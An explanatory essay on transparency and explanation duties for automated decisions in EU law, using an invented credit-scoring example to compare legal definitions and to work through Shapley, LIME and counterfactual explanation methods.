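# Transparency as tracing the factors behind an AI decision: explanation, records and audit in European law

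## An automated refusal and the people who must answer for it

Companies and public authorities in the European Union use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. When software contributes to a decision about a person, European law requires some degree of transparency from the organisations behind it. Lawyers, engineers and legislators have conflicting definitions of transparency, but they all mean some way for an outsider to learn what a system did, or at least that it exists.

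Lawyers speak of automated decision-making when no human seriously weighs the result. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives two typical cases: a scoring model that turns down a loan within minutes, and fraud software that deactivates a driver's account.

### A score of 30

The following example is invented. A phone company offers contracts with monthly bills and would like to avoid customers who will not pay them. It gives every applicant a score:

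score = 50 + (income in thousands of euros − 30) − 10 × (missed payments) + 2 × (years at the current address)

The company deducts a further 10 points if the applicant has missed at least one payment and has also lived at the address for under two years. It approves anyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant has an income of 28,000 euros, one missed payment and one year at the current address. The sum is 50 − 2 − 10 + 2 − 10 = 30, and the company refuses the contract. (Real disputes do start this way. A judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in 2025 goes back to an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator turned away, on credit grounds, over a contract worth ten euros a month.)

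The formula is a *model*, a rule that turns facts about a person into a result. The *factors*, which machine-learning researchers call features, are the facts that go in, here income, missed payments and years at the address. The *parameters* are the fixed numbers inside the rule, such as the 10 points for each missed payment. The *output* is the result, here 30. The *threshold* is 50, and the *decision* is the refusal.

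The system's output is distinct from the company's decision. The applicant scores 30 whatever the company does with the score, and if the threshold were 25 instead of 50, the same applicant would have a phone. An applicant who asks for the reason is therefore asking both how the score came to be 30 and why the threshold was 50, and different people may have settled each of these.

Anyone who has this formula can trace the applicant's score. The income lowered it by two points, and the year at the address raised it by two. Only the last deduction cannot be assigned to a single factor, because it resulted from the combination of the missed payment and the short stay, not from either alone.

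Developers seldom set the parameters of a modern scoring model by hand. They run a learning algorithm on the records of past customers, which adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit what those customers went on to do. A neural network with 20 factors, two layers of 64 units each and a single output is small by current standards, but it has 5,569 parameters. The applicant's income enters the network through 64 separate weights, and each unit in the first layer adds the weighted income to the other 19 weighted factors. The network then applies a non-linear function to each sum, commonly one that turns negative values into zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which mixes them all again. A weight that matters a good deal for one applicant can have no effect for another, because the unit output it multiplies is zero.

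None of those 5,569 numbers represents "points off for a missed payment". The effect of a missed payment depends on all the other factors, much as the last deduction in the phone company's formula depends on the address, but here such dependencies run through the whole calculation. A printout of every parameter would not help the applicant understand the decision.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introductory page to the EU's artificial intelligence law, says that it is often impossible to find out why a system decided as it did, and that this makes unfair treatment hard to detect. This is slightly loose, because a developer can inspect every parameter and repeat every multiplication. The difficulty is getting from the arithmetic to a reason that a person could check or dispute. Secrecy is a much more ordinary obstacle, because the phone company's short formula is just as opaque as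 a neural network to an applicant who never sees it. Disclosure would remove the secrecy but do little about the complexity.

### Who wants to know what

Few phone companies build their own credit models. In this example, the phone company buys its scores from a credit agency, the *score supplier*, which runs a model built by a software *developer*. The phone company chose the threshold and sends out the refusals.

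The applicant wants to know which details counted against them, whether those details are correct, and what would have to change. Perhaps the missed payment belongs to somebody else with the same name. The phone company may be unable to help, because all it received was the number 30. It cares whether the scores are accurate, because it loses revenue whenever it refuses a reliable customer. The supplier knows the factors and where the data came from, but it has commercial reasons for keeping the formula from competitors and from applicants who might game it. The developer has little interest in a single refusal and looks at error rates over many thousands of applicants. A model can have a low error rate and still produce an absurd result for a particular person.

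A regulator also looks at the whole population, but to check whether the model complies with the law. It might ask whether giving points for years at an address disadvantages recent immigrants, who can't have lived anywhere in the country for long. A court usually has to decide whether a single refusal was lawful, on evidence that both sides can contest. The same refusal therefore raises questions about one person's data, the model's average behaviour and the company's choice of threshold, and an answer that satisfies one party can be useless to another. For example, the model's error rate doesn't help the applicant, and a regulator learns next to nothing about the treatment of immigrants from hearing that one applicant missed a payment.

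### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability more narrowly than everyday speech does, where "accountable" often means little more than responsible or well-behaved. In his definition, which much of the literature has adopted, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament or any other body with the standing to question and judge the actor.

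On this definition, the phone company, the supplier and the developer can all be accountable, but the scoring model cannot, because no forum can sanction a formula. The applicant is a weak forum, with the right to ask questions and argue but hardly any power to impose consequences. The applicant can, however, take the matter to a body that has this power. Explaining the decision to the applicant is therefore not enough for accountability, but an applicant who has no idea what went wrong will find it hard to interest a regulator or a judge.

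Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply legally compliant information about its automated decisions. Sanctions can also be large. Rijo links a fine of 825 million euros against Uber to automated decisions about people.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the standard example of a breakdown in accountability. The tax authority used a learning algorithm to help assess benefit claims, and the algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and some lost their children to foster care. When victims challenged the system, they were told that officials had no access to the inputs, and some officials reportedly defended decisions by pointing to the algorithm. The authority had a clear duty to answer for its decisions, but the officials who spoke for it lacked the information to explain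 them.

When a chain of companies is involved in a refusal, each can deny responsibility. The phone company can say that it relied on the supplier's score, the supplier can say that it made no decision, and the developer can say that it has never heard of the applicant. Whether these defences succeed depends on which legal duties each company has.

### The two regulations

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Most of its duties fall on the *controller*, the body that decides why and how to process the data. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Other articles entitle that person to information about the logic involved.

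The Court of Justice used Article 22 to deal with one way that companies pass responsibility for a decision to each other. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, maintained that it only supplied scores and that its clients took the decisions. The clients could not explain scores they had bought, so the person refused risked having nobody to ask. In December 2023 the court held that the score can itself count as an automated decision when the client "draws strongly" on it. As Rijo notes, that brought credit agencies within Article 22 alongside lenders. In the example, if the phone company turns away practically everyone who scores under 50, the supplier has to answer under the GDPR for the score of 30, while the phone company still has to answer for the cutoff of 50.

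The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk posed by how they are used. It bans a few practices, imposes extensive duties for *high-risk* uses, and requires simple disclosure in cases such as chatbots. These duties fall on the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and on the *deployer*, who uses it. In the example, the developer is a provider and the phone company is a deployer. The supplier could be either, depending on whether it markets the system under its own name.

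Credit scoring is one of the high-risk uses, but whether this covers phone contracts is less obvious. The European Commission addressed the question in May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to the law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the draft treats credit checks as high-risk where they determine access to essential services, including telecommunications, housing, electricity and basic bank accounts. Premium credit cards and stock trading are excluded. A court could disagree with the Commission's interpretation, but it would be risky for a phone company to rely on that.

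The Act covers a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*. The Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The phone company's scoring formula is therefore probably not an AI system if an analyst there made up the 10 points per missed payment, but the case for including it is much stronger if a learning algorithm fitted that number to past customers. The GDPR does not make this distinction. The formula is best treated as a readable stand-in for a learned model.

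### Which duties apply in December 2026

The AI Act takes effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed the dates of some of them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original high-risk rules would have begun to apply to companies like the one in the example. The dates below come from the regulation and match those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and in *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

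| Date | What starts to apply | Bearing on the phone company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff AI literacy, first bans (including social scoring) | Must support its staff's understanding of the system |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; governance bodies | None directly |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes | Matters only if it uses a chatbot or AI-generated content |
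| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material; end of a grace period for marking AI-generated content | None |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) | The main duties |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) | None |

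If the phone company delivers its refusal through a chatbot, the applicant must already be told that the chatbot is a machine. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of that rule began on 2 August, and national authorities enforce it for most systems. But the AI Act does not yet oblige anyone to document the scoring model, log what it did with this applicant's data, or assign a competent person to oversee it. The Omnibus postponed those duties by sixteen months.

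In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council blame the delay on missing technical standards and on member states that were late in setting up their authorities. The standards matter because a provider who follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026, fourteen months before the new date, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The developer of a credit model therefore had no harmonised standard for logging to follow.

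Some credit models will remain outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in use before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, further copies of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Public authorities must bring their systems into compliance by 2 August 2030, but private companies have no final deadline. On this wording, a phone company could keep using its 2026 scoring model for years, and it has some incentive not to improve it.

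The Omnibus did not delay Article 86, the AI Act's own right to an explanation, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on a high-risk system from Annex III, and the article that defines high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also covers Article 86, because it extends to the whole Act except the bans. An applicant whom the phone company refuses in December 2026 could try to invoke Article 86, but relying on the GDPR would be much safer.

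## The competing definitions of transparency

The GDPR and the AI Act both require transparency, but neither regulation defines the word in a binding article. Expert groups, standards bodies and governments have written many definitions, and have added explainability, interpretability and traceability to the vocabulary. Müller's *Transparency of Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of AI laws around the world, finds no common understanding of these terms. Some lawmakers treat them as synonyms, while others give them separate or partly overlapping meanings. Müller attributes this to the speed of lawmaking, cultural differences and regulators initially working in isolation.

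### Three ways to trace a refusal

Suppose the applicant who scored 30 asks the phone company to trace the decision, and the company answers with a history of what happened. At 14:02 on a certain day, version 3.1 of the model received an income of 28,000 euros, one missed payment and one year at the current address. It returned 30, and the company's software compared this with the threshold of 50 and sent the refusal. *Record traceability* is the ability to reconstruct events in this way. Even an accurate log may not show whether the missed payment or the recent move lowered the score. If the model is a neural network, the company may not know either. The log also doesn't contain any reason for refusing people who score 30.

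The company could instead show how the score depended on the inputs, which is *factor tracing*. The missed payment lowered the score by 10 points by itself and by another 10 in combination with the short stay. With a clean payment record, the applicant would have scored 50 and got the phone. Anyone with the formula can work this out, even if the company kept no log. But without a log, the company can't prove that it used this version of the formula on the day, or show which database supplied the missed payment, and the source matters a lot if the payment belongs to someone else. Factor tracing also doesn't show whether it is fair to award points for staying at one address.

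A third possible answer is a justification. The company could say that it is in effect lending money, that people who have missed bills are more likely to miss more, and that it may decline customers on those grounds. This could well persuade a judge that the policy is lawful. But an employee could write it without looking at the log or the formula, and it doesn't explain this refusal, because another applicant with one missed payment, an income of 40,000 euros and three years at the same address would score 56 and be accepted.

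Most official definitions cover record traceability, factor tracing or some mixture of the two. Very few include justification.

### The Expert Group and the AI Act

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The group made transparency one of seven requirements and divided it into traceability, explainability and communication. In 2020 it turned the guidelines into a questionnaire for organisations, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*. The glossary defines traceability as the ability to "track the journey of a data input" from sampling and labelling to the decision. The questions on traceability are whether the organisation can trace back which data the system used for a decision and which model or rules led to it, and whether it keeps adequate logs. A company with good logs could answer yes to these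 questions even if nobody understands the neural network it uses.

The Expert Group defines explainability as covering both the technical process and the reasoning behind a decision. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with a machine, what it is for and how often it is wrong. The categories overlap, because the 2019 guidelines also put tracing under explainability. In a passage reproduced in PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, technical explainability requires that human beings can understand and trace the system's decisions. Tracing in this sense is much closer to tracing the factors behind a decision.

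The group also conceded that explaining which combination of factors led to an output "is not always possible". In such cases, traceability, auditability (roughly, whether outsiders can test the system) and communication about the system's capabilities may have to suffice, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. De Streel, Bibal and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Black Box*, read this as allowing audits to serve as an alternative to explanations for some systems. That may be sensible advice for an engineer with an opaque model, but it serves the applicant poorly, because an audit of the whole model won't reveal that somebody else's missed payment is on the applicant's file.

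EU legislators adapted the group's definition in Recital 27 of the AI Act. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, says that transparent systems allow "appropriate traceability and explainability". It adds that people should know when they are interacting with AI, deployers should know what the system can and cannot do, and affected persons should know their rights. The group's three elements did not include information about rights. The recital doesn't specify what makes traceability or explainability "appropriate", and it presents the whole list as non-binding principles. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article, but nobody can be fined for breaching a recital.

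In the headings of the binding articles, "transparency" mostly refers to what the Expert Group called communication. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers information that helps them interpret and use a high-risk system. According to *Recital 72* of the EU AI Act, this transparency must be in place before the system goes on the market. Article 50 contains the disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes. *Transparency Obligations*, a page on an independent information site, counts these as four duties shared between providers and deployers. Traceability appears in Article 12, under record-keeping, and the refused person's right to an explanation appears in Article 86, so an applicant who searched the Act for "transparency" could easily miss that right.

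### Factors, logic and results

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, gives more weight to the people affected by AI decisions. Under its *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, organisations should promote a general understanding of AI systems and make people aware when they are dealing with one. "Where feasible and useful", they should also give plain information on the "sources of data/input, factors, processes and/or logic" behind a decision, so that those affected can understand it. Separately, they should give people harmed by the output enough information to challenge it.

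The "and/or" gives companies a lot of leeway. The phone company could name its data sources, omit the factors, and argue that it has helped the applicant understand the output. Any stricter requirement would have to come from the separate clause about challenges. The original 2019 wording, which was revised in 2024, was stricter because it tied plain information on the factors and the logic directly to the ability to challenge an outcome, with no exception for feasibility. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, a comparison of AI rules in different countries, finds that governments share the concern about hidden factors but address it with different requirements.

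Technical standards come closer to a definition of factor tracing. The international bodies ISO and IEC published a common vocabulary, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022). ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, uses the standard's definition of explainability, which requires a system to be able to show people the "important factors" behind its results in terms they can follow. The definition says that the explanation should answer "why" without arguing that the system took the best course of action. It does not specify which factors are important. The applicant's income lowered the score by two points and a missed payment lowered it by up to 20, so somebody has to decide whether to mention income too.

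The same standard defines transparency separately, as the property that appropriate information about a system is available to the relevant stakeholders. This information can include design choices, data sources, performance and known limitations. A supplier could publish all of it without explaining any individual score, or do the reverse. The European standards bodies adopted the vocabulary in June 2023, as BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023) records.

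A further standard, ISO's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), followed in November 2025. It lists the kinds of information that different stakeholders might need. The summary in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) includes, among other things, intended and precluded uses, inputs and outputs, logging, and access to a system's internal elements. The taxonomy is a useful checklist for suppliers, but it provides a vocabulary for disclosures without prescribing how to make them.

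The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the terms differently in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. Transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the result means to the user. In the example, the log of the refusal would provide transparency, and an account of how the model combined its inputs would provide explainability. Interpretability would mean telling the applicant that 30 points indicate a high risk of unpaid bills.

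The question of why a system made a decision falls under explainability in the ISO vocabulary and under interpretability in the American one. Participants in standards discussions recorded by the AI Standards Hub proposed another meaning of interpretability, which includes how easily a stakeholder can grasp that different inputs could lead to different outcomes. The engineers' association IEEE makes explainability depend on transparency, defining it as the extent to which a stakeholder can readily understand the information "made transparently available", as quoted in Orange's *For a contextual approach to explainability*. A company that promises "explainable AI" in a contract should say whose definition it is using.

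### The main parameters of a recommendation

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, contains a more concrete duty. Article 27 requires platforms that recommend content or products to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, together with any options for changing them. The description must explain why the platform suggests certain information to a user, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The law uses "parameter" to mean a criterion, so it corresponds to a factor in the credit model, not to one of that model's parameters.

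Slightly older rules on rankings use the same phrase. De Streel and colleagues quote it from the EU's 2019 regulation on relations between platforms and businesses, and from the Consumer Rights Directive as revised that year. Under the regulation's recitals, platforms should select a limited set of the most relevant parameters from a possibly much larger number. The regulation also states that platforms need not disclose their algorithms. A hotel that wants to rank higher on a booking site would probably find a short list of what affects its ranking more useful than the source code.

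Refusing a phone contract is not a recommendation, so Article 27 doesn't apply to the company in the example. If it did, the company might publish a notice that payment history counts most, followed by income and time at the current address, and say why. The requirement to give reasons is unusual, and those reasons would partly justify the weighting. But the notice would be the same for every customer, so although it would help someone thinking of applying, it wouldn't tell the refused applicant about the missed payment on file.

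### The 2017 dispute over the GDPR

Academics long argued over whether European law entitles a person to more than such a general notice. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require controllers that take automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" before they decide. Article 15 entitles people to request the same information at any later time. Only recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". According to *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023), Goodman and Flaxman were the first to suggest that these provisions together create a right to explanation.

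In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no right to an explanation existed. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision, and information given before a decision from information given after it. Articles 13 and 14 apply before a decision, when a company can only describe the system in general because there is no result to explain yet. They argued that Article 15 covered the same general information because it uses the same words, and that only a non-binding recital explicitly promised an explanation. Nannini summarises their position in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* as a "right to be informed" that automated decisions existed and how they generally worked. The applicant could learn that the company scores payment history, but could not demand to know that one missed payment had lowered the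 score by 20 points.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles defended the right later that year. They argued that information is only "meaningful" if the person can use it, for instance to contest a decision. They also disputed the distinction between explaining a system's general functioning and explaining a specific decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a complete description of the system and one's own data are enough to derive the specific result. The applicant could do this by hand with the phone company's formula. It is also possible in principle with a neural network, but a full list of its parameters would be useless to the applicant, so the distinction still matters in practice for the models that cause most of the trouble.

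Other scholars looked for positions in between. Malgieri and Comandé proposed a right to "legibility", which combines information about the system with an understandable account of the individual decision. Kaminski read the GDPR as layered, giving individuals meaningful information and regulators and experts deeper access. Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to explanation was worth having. Gyevnar and colleagues describe the risk behind that doubt, which is that poor automated decisions might become acceptable as long as the person receives some explanation, even one that does not help them challenge the decision.

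Official guidance did not settle much. The European data protection authorities told controllers to find simple ways of conveying "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in a decision. De Streel and colleagues point out that a rationale and a list of criteria differ and require different technical methods. A 2020 study for the European Parliament, quoted in Pavlidis's *Unlocking the Black Box* (2024), recommended clarifying that controllers should try to specify "what factors have determined unfavourable assessments or decisions", which suggests that the existing text was not clear enough. The Court of Justice decided the central question in 2025, largely in favour of a right to explanation.

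Outside the EU, *What goes into an explanation?* by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, similarly distinguishes process-based explanations of how an organisation governs its system from outcome-based explanations of a particular decision. The ICO expects organisations to consider both.

The table compares the main definitions of transparency. Only the GDPR and Digital Services Act rows describe legally binding duties.

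| Definition | Object | Audience | Timing | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Group: traceability | Data, model and logs behind a decision | The organisation and its auditors | Whole life of the system | Nobody can tell which model version produced the 30 |
| Expert Group: explainability | Technical process and reasoning | People affected by the decision | Mainly afterwards | An account the applicant cannot understand, unless the model is a black box and other measures replace it |
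| AI Act, recital 27 | Traceability, explainability, notices and rights | People dealing with AI, deployers, affected persons | Development and use | Nothing by itself; it guides the reading of the articles |
| OECD principle 1.3 | Data sources, factors, processes and/or logic | Affected people | Mainly afterwards | Too little information to challenge the refusal |
| ISO/IEC 22989: explainability | Important factors behind a result | Humans in general | With or after the result | A printout of parameters that nobody can interpret |
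| ISO/IEC 22989: transparency | Appropriate information about the system | Relevant stakeholders | Any time | A supplier hides known limitations from the phone company |
| NIST: transparency | What happened in the system | People interacting with it | Any time | No information about the system or its output |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Main criteria and reasons for their weight | All users of a platform | In advance | Terms that leave out a leading criterion |
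| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Logic involved and likely consequences | The person whose data it is | In advance and on request | "We use an algorithm" as the whole answer |

### Explanation without disclosure

Also in 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and a group of computer scientists and lawyers argued that a decision can be explained without exposing the system's inner workings, just as we accept explanations from other people without tracing the signals through their neurons. They said an AI system's explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. The score supplier could answer all three for the applicant and keep its formula secret. Pavlidis goes further, regarding explainability as more important than transparency and much harder to achieve.

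Busuioc, Curtin and Almada see a danger in this separation. Nannini cites their 2023 article on companies' incentives to protect trade secrets by limiting disclosure. The article contrasts disclosure, where outsiders see the documents or the model, with communication, where the company chooses what to tell them about something that remains hidden. For example, the supplier could truthfully write to the applicant that an income below 30,000 euros lowered the score. But that accounts for two points out of twenty, and an applicant without the formula cannot tell what the letter left out.

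Their criticism of the draft AI Act follows from this. Providers could meet many of the information duties with instructions and performance statistics while revealing almost nothing about how the system works. The authorities could obtain training data and, on a reasoned request, source code, but confidentiality rules would stop most of what they learned from reaching journalists, researchers or the public. People harmed by a system had no right to information and no way to complain to the market surveillance authority. The adopted Act answers part of this criticism by including a right to complain to that authority and a right to an explanation for affected persons, which Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems* also notes as new. The objections to confidentiality and to the explainer's interest in the explanation still have force.

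The two camps are concerned with different readers. Doshi-Velez and colleagues are right that an applicant can do more with a short account of the decisive factors than with a model file. But unless someone independent can compare that account with the model, the applicant is relying entirely on the supplier's good faith.

Lawyers and computer scientists also mean different things by the same words. In technical work on explainable AI, as Gyevnar and colleagues describe it, transparency is a property of an algorithm and means the same as interpretability. A model is transparent if it is simple enough for a reasonably skilled person to follow unaided. The phone company's formula would be transparent in this sense even if it were locked in a safe, though lawyers would call that secrecy. For lawyers, transparency concerns the dealings between a system's owners, its users and wider society, and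 it serves other ends, such as allocating blame when something goes wrong.

Explainability is a separate property, which Gyevnar and colleagues define as a system's ability to provide automatically generated explanations with its outputs. A simple linear formula does not qualify by itself, because its weights mean little to a layperson, but a neural network can qualify once a developer adds software that generates explanations. They warn computer scientists not to treat legal transparency requirements as engineering instructions that good design alone can satisfy. They also distinguish transparency that empowers users, such as help in interpreting outputs, from transparency that serves compliance, such as technical documentation and logs. They expect standards bodies to favour the compliance kind, because industry strongly influences them.

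### One broad term or several narrow ones

There is a decent case for leaving "transparency" broad. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) holds that there are almost as many forms of explainability as there are problems to solve with it, from hidden discrimination in credit scoring to doctors' need to understand a diagnostic tool. The right form depends on the harm, so a law that covers credit models, chatbots and medical devices can hardly prescribe one kind of information for all of them. A narrow definition would also be easier to evade. If transparency meant only a list of factors, a company could delete its logs and still comply. A definition built around today's explanation software might be obsolete in a few years.

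A broad term lets the company choose the least demanding interpretation. It could announce on its website that it uses automated scoring, keep flawless logs, and never tell an applicant which factor mattered. It could then credibly claim to provide the traceability in recital 27, and argue for years about how much explainability was "appropriate".

People who check compliance end up dividing transparency into separate categories. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, began with the Expert Group's seven principles, including transparency, to translate the Act into concrete checks. They found that these principles only partly captured what the Act requires, so they added four categories, including technical documentation and record keeping. They put tamper-evident logs "for traceability" under human oversight.

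The broad term does little harm in a preamble, where it can remind courts and standards bodies of several aims at once. The narrow approach is clearly better for a duty owed to a particular person, which should state what information the person gets, from whom and when. The Parliament's 2020 study comes close to this when it says that an explanation should specify which factors determined an unfavourable decision. The supplier's letter about income would not meet that requirement.

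## Computing which factors produced a decision

A supplier whose model is a neural network can't tell from its parameters how much a missed payment counts against an applicant, but it can feed the network altered versions of the applicant's data and record how the score changes. Most methods for explaining individual decisions do some version of this. *Feature attribution* gives each factor a number for its contribution to one output, and a *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the inputs would have produced a different outcome. Both also work on the phone company's formula, where the results are easy to check by hand.

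### Dividing the points between the factors

An attribution compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant, who in this example has an income of 30,000 euros, no missed payments and five years at the same address. The reference applicant scores 50 + 0 − 0 + 10 = 60, which is 30 points more than the refused applicant. The attribution divides these 30 points among income, missed payments and address.

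One could change the reference applicant's factors to the refused applicant's one at a time and record how far the score falls at each step. Lowering the income to 28,000 euros always lowers the score by 2 points. Adding the missed payment lowers it by 10 points if the time at the address is still five years, but by 20 if it has already been reduced to one year, because the combination triggers the extra deduction. Shortening the time at the address lowers the score by 8 points before the missed payment is added and by 18 after. The points attributed to these two factors therefore depend on the order of the steps, and nothing in the formula makes one order correct.

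In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem for teams, where each member's contribution depends on who has already joined. He averaged each member's contribution over every possible order of joining. Three factors can be ordered in six ways, and the missed payment comes before the address in three of them. Its contribution is therefore (3 × −10 + 3 × −20) / 6 = −15. The address gets (3 × −8 + 3 × −18) / 6 = −13 and income gets −2, so the three contributions add up to −30.

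The general formula for the contribution of factor *i* is:

φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, and S runs through every group of factors that leaves out *i*. v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S change before *i*. For the missed payment, S can be empty, income alone, address alone, or both. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the drops in score are 10, 10, 20 and 20, so the formula again gives −15.

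*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on Shapley values and is now one of the most widely used attribution methods. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that express an output as a base value plus one number per factor, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the output, an absent factor must get zero, and if the model changes so that a factor adds at least as much as before, that factor's number must not fall. SHAP usually compares the applicant with a sample of people, called the *background data*, and averages the results.

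The proof establishes a unique answer only after someone has chosen the reference. Suppose the reference applicant has lived at the address for one year, like the refused applicant, and so scores 52. Time at the address is now the same in both cases and contributes nothing. The missed payment always triggers the extra deduction, so it lowers the score by 20 points whatever order the factors are taken in.

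| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income | Missed payment | Address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 euros, none missed, five years | 60 | −2 | −15 | −13 | −30 |
| 30,000 euros, none missed, one year | 52 | −2 | −20 | 0 | −22 |

Both rows correctly describe the same refusal by the same formula, but time at the address accounts for almost half of the refusal in the first row and none of it in the second. A supplier could therefore avoid discussing its points for years at an address, which might disadvantage recent immigrants, by choosing the second reference.

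The computation needed for exact values also grows quickly as factors are added. Each factor requires a comparison for every possible group of the other factors, so a model with 20 factors needs 524,288 comparisons per factor. Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample of these comparisons.

### Fitting a line around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had introduced a different method a year earlier, called LIME. The software creates altered versions of the applicant, often thousands of them, and runs the model on each. It gives each version a weight according to how close it is to the real applicant, and then fits a simple linear formula to the weighted results. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

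L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, L is the weighted squared error between f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, which can for instance rule out formulas with more than a few factors. The weight of an altered version z is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is its distance from the applicant x. The developer has to choose σ, which determines how quickly the weights fall with distance.

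The width of the neighbourhood can change the answer a lot. Suppose the altered versions keep the applicant's income and missed payment and vary only the length of stay at the address. For stays of six months, one year and eighteen months, the scores are 29, 30 and 31, so the fitted line rises by 2 points a year. For stays of zero, one and two years, the scores are 28, 30 and 42, and the line rises by 7 points a year, because a stay of two years avoids the extra deduction. A supplier could honestly give an applicant either number. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined how LIME samples and fits these lines, and concluded that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's results.

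LIME can still be very useful to a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that classified messages from online discussion groups as Christian or atheist. The program was right on 94% of new messages, but the explanation of one prediction showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were from the atheist group. The coefficients didn't need to be exact, because any sizeable weight on "Posting" showed that something was wrong. But an applicant who wants to know whether the missed payment or the address mattered more needs more precise coefficients.

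Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if the weights follow one particular formula. LIME's usual weights are chosen by rule of thumb, so the contributions it assigns to the factors may not add up to the model's output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, acknowledged that even the best straight line may fit poorly if the model is strongly non-linear even for cases similar to the applicant's. They suggested estimating how well the line fits and showing the user that estimate.

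### The nearest applicant whom the company would accept

Two of the scholars who argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to explanation proposed, later that year, a kind of explanation that would not require companies to convey a model's logic. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggested telling people which values led to the result, and which other values would have led to a different one if everything else had stayed the same. To find those values, the software keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered applicant x′ that solves

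min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired score, 50 in the example, and d measures how far x′ is from the real applicant. The first term penalises scores that differ from 50, and the software raises λ until the score is close enough to 50.

For the refused applicant, three single changes would each produce exactly 50 points:

- no missed payment: 50 − 2 − 0 + 2 = 50
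- six years at the address: 50 − 2 − 10 + 12 = 50
- an income of 48,000 euros: 50 + 18 − 10 + 2 − 10 = 50

Combinations work too. An income of 36,000 euros and two years at the address give 50 + 6 − 10 + 4 = 50.

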